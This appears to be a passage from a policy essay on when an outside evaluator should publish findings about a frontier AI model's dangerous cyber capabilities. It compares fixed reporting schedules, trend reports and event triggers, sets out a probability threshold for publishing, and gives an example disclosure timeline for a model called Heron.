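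The United States now has a coordinator for software flaws. The June order created a clearinghouse for them, and in July the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had begun to receive and rank them. It checks reported flaws, reduces duplicate scanning and helps distribute patches. An evaluator could send it a flaw that Heron found in a real product, but Heron's general ability to take over networks is outside its scope because there is nothing to patch.

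*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center for biology, where government and companies could exchange classified information. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks cyber arrangements won't transfer well to biology, because real cases of biological misuse are rare and much of the threat information is secret. Export-control law can also make it a crime to pass on weapons-related findings, so a company may find it safer to say nothing. The center would need to give legal protection to companies that report in good faith, and keep their reports from anyone who might use them to punish the companies. Companies have good reason to insist on that separation after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June.

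### Fixed dates, trend reports and triggers

An evaluator could avoid most of these judgments by publishing on a fixed schedule. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators, with access much like an employee's, to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. METR ran a small pilot of embedded evaluation in March 2026, in which one person spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators. A fixed schedule makes it harder for a developer to argue over each report's date, but it can delay urgent findings. If findings arrive at random, they wait an average of about 46 days for the next quarterly report. In the open-model example, an evaluator with a finding 30 days before release would then publish 16 days after release, and the warning would be worth 68.6 instead of 93.2. Quarterly reporting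 therefore needs an exception for urgent findings.

The effect of a fixed deadline depends heavily on what happens if the work isn't finished in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for a mandatory CAISI test before release, under which the developer could ship if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute objects that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staffing. The requirement also gives the developer little reason to help the testers finish quickly. The developer has more reason to help if the evaluator will publish at the deadline regardless.

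A trend report can describe what the leading models can do without naming any of them. This gives attackers no particular model to steal or jailbreak and developers less reason to retaliate. Combining many models and tests also makes the conclusion less vulnerable to one faulty range. A trend report suits biology, where preparation is slow, but it puts much less pressure on a particular launch, since no developer has to answer for it. Readers may also mistake a trend for a forecast. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, states that the report is not a prediction.

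An evaluator can also agree to publish when a certain event occurs, such as a downloadable model coming within a set distance of the closed model's score. In the closed-model example, attackers get the capability on day 120 and defenders need 63 days, so the evaluator could wait until day 57 without losing any of the modelled protection. But if an equivalent downloadable model arrived on day 80 and the evaluator still published on day 57, attackers would do about 7 units of harm. A public jailbreak is a worse trigger, because attackers already have the capability by then. Triggers work best when they can only move publication earlier than a fixed date, which still applies if the event never happens.

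### Objections to the rule

Nobody can measure how bad a false alarm is on a scale where total harm is 100, so the difference between a threshold of 66% and one of 70% means nothing. The rule is more useful for finding out why people disagree. Two colleagues who are both 80% sure about a closed model but want different dates may disagree about whether its safeguards will hold, which they can test.

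The assumption that a second test is conclusive does more damage. Suppose it misses a true finding one time in ten and confirms a false one equally often. Publishing now is then better when

*q*/(1 − *q*) > 0.9 × *f* / (*B*(now) − 0.9 × *B*(later)).

The open model's threshold falls from 66% to 54%, and the closed model's from 91% to 68%. The closed model's threshold falls further because waiting now carries a one-in-ten chance of never publishing a warning worth 95. An evaluator that ran a third test after a disagreement would lose less, so the closed model's true threshold is probably between 68% and 91%. Even so, the advice to wait on closed models is much less secure than it seemed after the first calculation.

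The rule also includes a penalty for the evaluator if it raises a false alarm, but none if it stays silent about a real danger. Victims may also trust the evaluator less if they later learn that it knew about the danger and waited. Subtracting 10 from the value of waiting when the finding is true would lower the closed model's threshold from 91% to 70%.

An evaluator that wants attention can convince itself that *q* is high, and a developer has an incentive to argue that it is low. An outsider with no stake in the launch could estimate *q* instead, and the evaluator could publish that estimate with the result of the second test.

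Private notice also has critics, because it gives a few well-connected organisations a head start. Commey's model supports part of this complaint. If capable attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, secrecy mostly delays the defenders. This is a reason to keep the private period short, but the developer still needs some time to correct errors and strengthen its safeguards.

### Who hears about Heron, and when

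In the Heron example, if a second evaluator can't get access until general release, waiting for its result means publishing on 1 July instead of 20 May. With the same invented inputs, and safeguards that hold until the weights are released, publishing in May is better if the first evaluator is more than about 72% sure of its finding. If the safeguards fail on 1 June, the threshold is 54%. An evaluator that is 80% sure should publish in May in either case.

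The forty security teams get the model on 3 May but learn about the finding at the same time as everyone else. If each team had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the finding, telling all of them would create an 18% risk of an early leak. They can also already see for themselves what Heron does.

| Date | Who hears | What they hear |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | The developer | The publication terms: a warning at least 12 days before general release, and no power to block it |
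| 27 April | The developer's senior safety employee | The result, the transcripts and the date of 20 May |
| 29 April | The national cyber agency | The same |
| 6 May | The developer | The draft, with a week to ask for redactions |
| 13 May | The developer's board | Any disagreement that the safety employee hasn't settled |
| 20 May | Everyone, at the same hour | The preliminary report |
| 1 June | The second evaluator | How to run the test, with the transcripts withheld |
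| 1 July | Everyone | A full report or a correction, including the second evaluator's result and tests with safeguards on |
| 1 July | Authorised reviewers | The detailed evidence, under controlled access |
| 20 July | Everyone | A dated notice that anyone can now run Heron without safeguards |
| 20 October | Everyone | An update on what has changed and which claims held up |

If the developer brings general release forward to 18 May, the preliminary report comes out that day. If the developer decides after reading the July report to keep the weights private, the evaluator drops the 20 July notice and starts testing whether each new downloadable model can do what Heron did.
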